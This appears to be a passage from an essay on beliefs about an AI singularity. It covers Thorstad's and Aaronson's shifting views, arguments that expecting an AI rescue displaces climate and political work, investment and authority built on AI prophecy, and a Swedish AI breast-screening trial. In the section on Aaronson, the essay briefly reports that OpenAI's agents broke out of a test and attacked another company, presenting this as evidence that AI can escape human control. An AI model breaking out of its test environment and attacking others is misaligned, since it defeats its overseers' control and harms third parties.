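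David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the singularity hypothesis, argues that a small increase in a designer's ability can produce a much larger increase in the ability of the machine. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. This case can't show that the gains would continue through many generations of machines.

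The strongest reply to Thorstad is that AI can increase the amount of research as well as its quality. A company could run millions of copies of a good AI researcher, which might more than offset the increasing difficulty of making discoveries. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that something like this has begun, but not that it can last through the many further rounds Thorstad considers.

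Thorstad's case also doesn't affect many AI forecasts, because machines could do most office work, or make dangerous weapons easier to build, without an intelligence explosion. He acknowledges that some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an explosion, but says their supporters still have to show how less powerful machines could destroy humanity.

Only his first reason faces the reference class problem. He explains that an extraordinary claim is one with a low probability before the evidence comes in, and anyone estimating that probability has to choose past cases for comparison. People can test his other four reasons by measuring research effort, chip performance and the pace of AI progress, and should be able to find any errors in them that way.

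### Aaronson's change of mind

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted the singularity on its merits and later changed his mind. In 2008 he answered Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* with an essay, *The Singularity Is Far*. He shared Kurzweil's values, and wrote that if he could press a button to end loneliness, disease and death, he would hesitate for about five seconds. He thought that the "Rapture of the Nerds" broke no law of physics and might happen one day.

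Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. Researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that came first. A goal so far away might turn out to be the wrong one. Enough clever people were already thinking about it. He was wary of expecting a glorious future because of the doomsday argument, an inference from our place in the order of human births that humanity may not last long. In his own experience of AI research, he had seen exciting progress but a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he expected human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia".

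Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. That was a good objection to the guess that AI was centuries away, but it gave no reason to think AI was near.

By December 2023 Aaronson had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and in *On being wrong about AI* he admitted his mistake. He had demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected little change. Someone who has no idea when AI will arrive can't be confident that it is centuries away. He still knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened, and pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't expected progress to come from simply enlarging neural networks either.

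Aaronson went much further in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published in September 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and AI had helped solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He recalls that twenty years earlier even his sceptical colleagues would have said that events like these would be the time to panic. To people who say that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky seems like a messianic prophet, he answers "yes, yes, and yes". But he says people no longer have to trust arguments and extrapolations, because they can read the news. He compares this to accepting Jesus only after the Second Coming, which requires no faith. He now thinks the singularity has already started, though it is "wildly unevenly distributed".

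Aaronson's history makes the belief harder to debunk, because he resisted it for years, takes little comfort in it, and adopted it when the evidence changed. But he is only one person, and he works in the field where AI has advanced fastest. A mathematician who may never again need to prove a theorem has more reason than a nurse to think that history has reached a turning point. The news he cites is strong evidence that machines can do original intellectual work and can escape human control, but much weaker evidence that they will soon end poverty or ageing.

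Aaronson doesn't claim to know how things will turn out. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that a certain kind of algebraic method can't efficiently perform one particular calculation on a grid of numbers. Mathematicians had considered it a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The next day, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson could not say whether a solution to P versus NP would come in a day or a year. He called the experience a "terrifying rollercoaster" and prayed that it would end in a world that he and his children would be glad to live in.

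## What does expecting a technological rescue do to politics and research?

Expecting a machine to solve a problem within a few years can do harm even if the forecast is correct, because people may stop working on the problem themselves and it may get worse while they wait. Critics of the AI industry often make this displacement argument. They also complain that people who promise a rescue gain money and authority long before anyone knows whether it will come. Defenders can answer that great hopes motivate people to build ambitious things.

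### Miracles as plans

In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein wrote that AGI was probably close and that nobody was prepared for it. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, answered in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought* that the timing was suspiciously convenient. He believed the Trump administration was taking the US government apart and saw no realistic way to undo the damage without a miracle. His example is air traffic controllers. AI may replace them one day, but someone who assumes it will arrive in time can treat losing the current controllers as an opportunity.

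Karpf compares this reasoning to venture capital. An investor who believes that AGI will exist in ten years works backwards to what it will need, such as more chips and far more electricity, and funds start-ups that promise to supply them. That can be a sensible way to invest, because one success may pay for many failures, but a government that closes a service before the replacement works has no such successes to offset a failure.

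A forecast being convenient is weak evidence that it is false, since convenient forecasts sometimes come true. But the displacement argument works even if the forecast is true, provided that hope leads people to drop work that was worth doing. Karpf names no official who cut a service because AGI was on its way. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suggests that believers might see no further need for governments to fund science, but it names nobody who has proposed this. The evidence is better on climate change, where a prominent person made the argument in public.

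### Schmidt's bet on the climate

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, spoke at a summit on AI and energy on 1 October 2024. He funds the think tank that held it, according to the newsletter Disconnect. Business Insider reports that he called AI "the arrival of an alien intelligence" and said that "we're not going to get there through conservation". When the presenters asked about conservation goals, he replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because people are "not organized to do it". In the same answer, according to ITPro, he admitted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

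Elsayed-Ali (2025) connects this with Altman's promise, a month earlier, that AI would help in "fixing the climate". Schmidt's version fits the displacement argument better, because he says organised human effort will fail and puts his hope in a power he describes as alien. His large stake in AI companies, which Gary Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, is a reason to check Schmidt's argument against the figures.

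Most of the figures below come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives its estimates of electricity use, and *AI and climate change* gives its estimates of what AI could save. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the higher of the two projections for 2030, which the agency published in November. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) adds that this projection assumes governments follow their stated policies.

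| Quantity | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres in 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours, up 17% in a year | Estimate of actual use |
| Electricity used by data centres in 2030 | 950 to 1,000 terawatt-hours | Projection |
| Carbon dioxide from data centres' electricity, about 2024 | 180 million tonnes, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel | Estimate of actual emissions |
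| The same in 2035 | About 350 million tonnes | Projection |
| Carbon dioxide that existing uses of AI could save in 2035 | 1,400 million tonnes | Possible only if they spread widely |

The figures support Schmidt in one respect, since data centres cause such a small share of emissions that stopping their growth would do little for the climate. But the known benefit is small too. If all the savings came about, they would exceed data centres' own emissions by about 1,050 million tonnes a year, or 3 per cent of current world emissions from burning fuel. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA's judgement that the possible cuts are "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

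The savings would come from using existing AI, for example to find methane leaks and run factories more efficiently. Companies would have to share data and train staff, and regulators would have to change some rules. The IEA sees no momentum that would ensure this. Schmidt made his bet because people aren't organised enough to cut emissions, but they may not be organised enough to use AI to cut them either. A breakthrough such as cheap fusion power, which the IEA's estimate excludes, might change that, though people would still have to build the reactors.

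Schmidt also treats the climate goals as something people either hit or miss. Cutting emissions is still worthwhile after the world has missed a target, because it limits further warming.

Many companies and institutions nevertheless say that AI will be good for the climate overall. *The AI climate hoax*, by the climate analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), found that most of the benefits people cite come from older and smaller kinds of machine learning, while most of the new harm probably comes from generative AI such as chatbots. According to Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), the study examined 154 claims and judged 74 per cent of them unproven, though an unproven claim may still be true. Friends of the Earth (2026) says the study found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to substantial and verifiable cuts in emissions. Both groups campaign on the environment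 and supported the study.

It is harder to say whether such claims have changed what companies do. Google's electricity use rose 37 per cent in 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon* reports that Google's emissions have risen 82 per cent since 2019, although the company promised to halve them by 2030. *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Meta is reconsidering one of its main climate promises.

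But the companies are still trying to limit their emissions. They bought record amounts of clean energy in 2024 and 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Google estimates that its emissions would have been five times larger without its clean-energy contracts and more efficient equipment, Trellis reports. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) quotes Google's commitment that AI's growth will not become "a rationale for lowering our environmental standards". Competition could explain the rise in emissions even if nobody at these companies believed that AI would repair the climate.

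Schmidt (2026) returned to the subject in a March article for Fortune, *Big tech should power its own AI ambitions*, arguing that companies should build data centres beside their own power sources to protect households from higher bills and help the United States win the AI race. He never mentions the climate in the article and evidently wants the data centres for other reasons, so the climate bet may have been more an answer to an objection than a motive.

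### Does hope reduce effort?

Psychologists have tested whether hope for a technical solution makes people do less. In 2014 Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens published experiments in which some people read that science was progressing fast, while others read texts that cast doubt on its progress. Those who read about fast progress were less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways, as the displacement argument predicts.

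Christine Merk and colleagues got the opposite result in 2016. They gave more than 650 people a chance to spend money on reducing emissions, after telling some of them about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those who were told spent more, apparently because the proposal frightened them. The effect of a technical remedy on effort may therefore depend on whether it reassures or alarms people. Neither experiment was about AI, which many people find both reassuring and alarming.

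American Protestants divided in a similar way. Charles Finney, a leading revivalist of the 1830s and a postmillennialist, told Christians that if the Church did its whole duty, the millennium might come to the United States within three years. For Finney that duty included opposing slavery, and he refused communion to slaveholders. Later in the century Dwight Moody, a premillennialist, expressed a view that gives believers less reason to reform society. He compared the world to a wrecked ship and said that God had given him a lifeboat and told him to save all he could.

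Joshua Himes, William Miller's chief publicist, had been an active abolitionist before he joined Miller's cause. The abolitionist leader William Lloyd Garrison complained that Miller's movement had carried away good campaigners and left them useless to abolitionism. His complaint is close to a direct observation of millenarian belief displacing political work, though he was competing for the same people's time.

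Progressive millennialism has often encouraged reform, while catastrophic millennialism has sometimes discouraged it. Such beliefs were not the only reason people supported or resisted reform, since Quakers opposed slavery without setting a date for the millennium. This evidence suggests that people who think AI will help only if they direct it well would be more willing to work on present problems than people who expect a superintelligence to solve them.

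### Money from prophecy

Sociologists of expectations observe that scientists have long used promises to attract funds. Promises about AI, however, are unusually large. Geraci argues that the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil reached the people who control public money. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science. According to Geraci, two of the foundation's officials, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, introduced the published papers with a call to make improving human performance a national priority. Bainbridge later helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible.

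Kurzweil also spoke to Congress in support of the nanotechnology programme, and Geraci says that advocacy by him and others led Congress to double its spending. This gives Kurzweil too much credit, because industry also wanted the money and the final law left out molecular manufacturing, the part closest to his hopes. Geraci himself says that most robotics research does not and cannot depend on promises of immortality. Firefighting robots, for example, are useful without such promises.

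The founding of DeepMind is a better example of prophecy attracting money, because people who expected superintelligence helped pay for a company that was trying to build it. In 2010 Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who needed funds to start the company, went to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel had started. Thiel became one of their first backers.

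The sums are now much larger. The IEA puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at more than 400 billion dollars in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests how belief can sustain investment on this scale. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so its claims are "nearly impossible to verify in the present" and investors have no clear moment to give up. Ordinary hype about a particular product fades when the product disappoints.

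Belsunces Gonçalves finds the definition, uses, arrival date and value of AGI vague. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly put a figure on its value by defining AGI as AI that could earn at least $100 billion in profit, a test that is easy to check but has little to do with whether a machine can think.

The paper analyses statements by people in the industry and does not measure how investors respond to them. Some of the forecasts are easier to verify than it suggests, because Kurzweil, Legg and the AI 2027 group have all given dates within the next few years. Investors also have commercial reasons to spend. Major AI providers told the IEA that their revenue had grown fivefold in a year and their active users threefold. An investor can fund a data centre for the rental income without believing that AI will abolish death. Nobody has worked out how much of the investment depends on such hopes.

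### Authority from prophecy

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that proponents of earlier technical fixes had to show how each one would solve the problem, whereas those who promise AGI need only say that it will be clever enough to find the answer. Any present drawback then looks small beside the future benefit. This describes Schmidt's bet well but Amodei less well, since Amodei explained which diseases he expected AI to defeat and what would slow the work.

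James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that warnings of disaster have the same effect as promises of rescue. He says that executives who warn about superintelligence while building it make themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians". Politicians then depend on them for advice, and public attention moves away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic surveillance. Religion News Service quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who similarly call talk of danger a "splashy way to hype" AI systems. Becker agrees with them.

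This theory explains Musk and Altman better than it explains Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban the product. O'Sullivan's best evidence is President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which mentioned workers' rights and discrimination but placed its strictest duties on companies that train very large models. But these are the same companies that O'Sullivan accuses of seeking light regulation, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

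The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms is easier to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. People who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that risk, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Present harms worried people more in every group. The experiments did not cover legislators or funding bodies, which have limited time and money and could still neglect present harms as a result.

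### Promises that help themselves come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. A hopeful prediction can work the same way. From the 1990s, chip makers published joint plans that turned Moore's law into a timetable, so each supplier knew what it had to deliver and expected the others to keep up. The trend Kurzweil projected forward therefore continued partly because engineers had agreed to work toward it.

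Belsunces Gonçalves writes that technological fictions can help bring the things they describe into being. AI companies need chips, power stations and skilled staff at the same time, and none of the suppliers would expand unless they expected the others to do so. Confidence has sped up AI, but the IEA thinks the growth of data centres will depend partly on investors' expectations of profit, so a loss of confidence could slow AI down.

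Belief in a technology can attract funding without making the technology work. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI for military use. Fear of Japanese competition helped to win the money. The programme funded some early self-driving vehicles, but the AI Now Institute notes that it failed even by its own standards.

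Geraci has asked whether writing prophecies or building machines does more to bring the promised future closer. In his 2018 essay for CenSAMM, he recalls an email from Moravec, who was then designing warehouse robots and said he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. The digital media scholar Nick Montfort distinguishes this "future making" from prediction. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who pointed the way to the internet by building a computer system that others could use. The system, developed in the 1960s, introduced the mouse and suited the way people worked.

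Geraci doubted that either activity would lead to immortal robots. Kurzweil was by then leading a team at Google whose software suggested quick replies to emails, and Geraci thought godlike machines were further from this than their supporters admitted. His judgement now looks half right, because software that predicts text has progressed from suggesting replies to completing a day of a programmer's work, while mind uploading seems no closer than it did in 2018.

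Some more modest promises about AI have already come true. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The software rated the risk in each scan so that one radiologist could read most scans and two could read the suspicious ones. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

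This benefit came from a specialised system, which doctors spent years testing to find out how well it worked. It also depended on radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Medical schools kept training them. If they had followed his advice, hospitals would now have too few radiologists to use the tool for reading scans.
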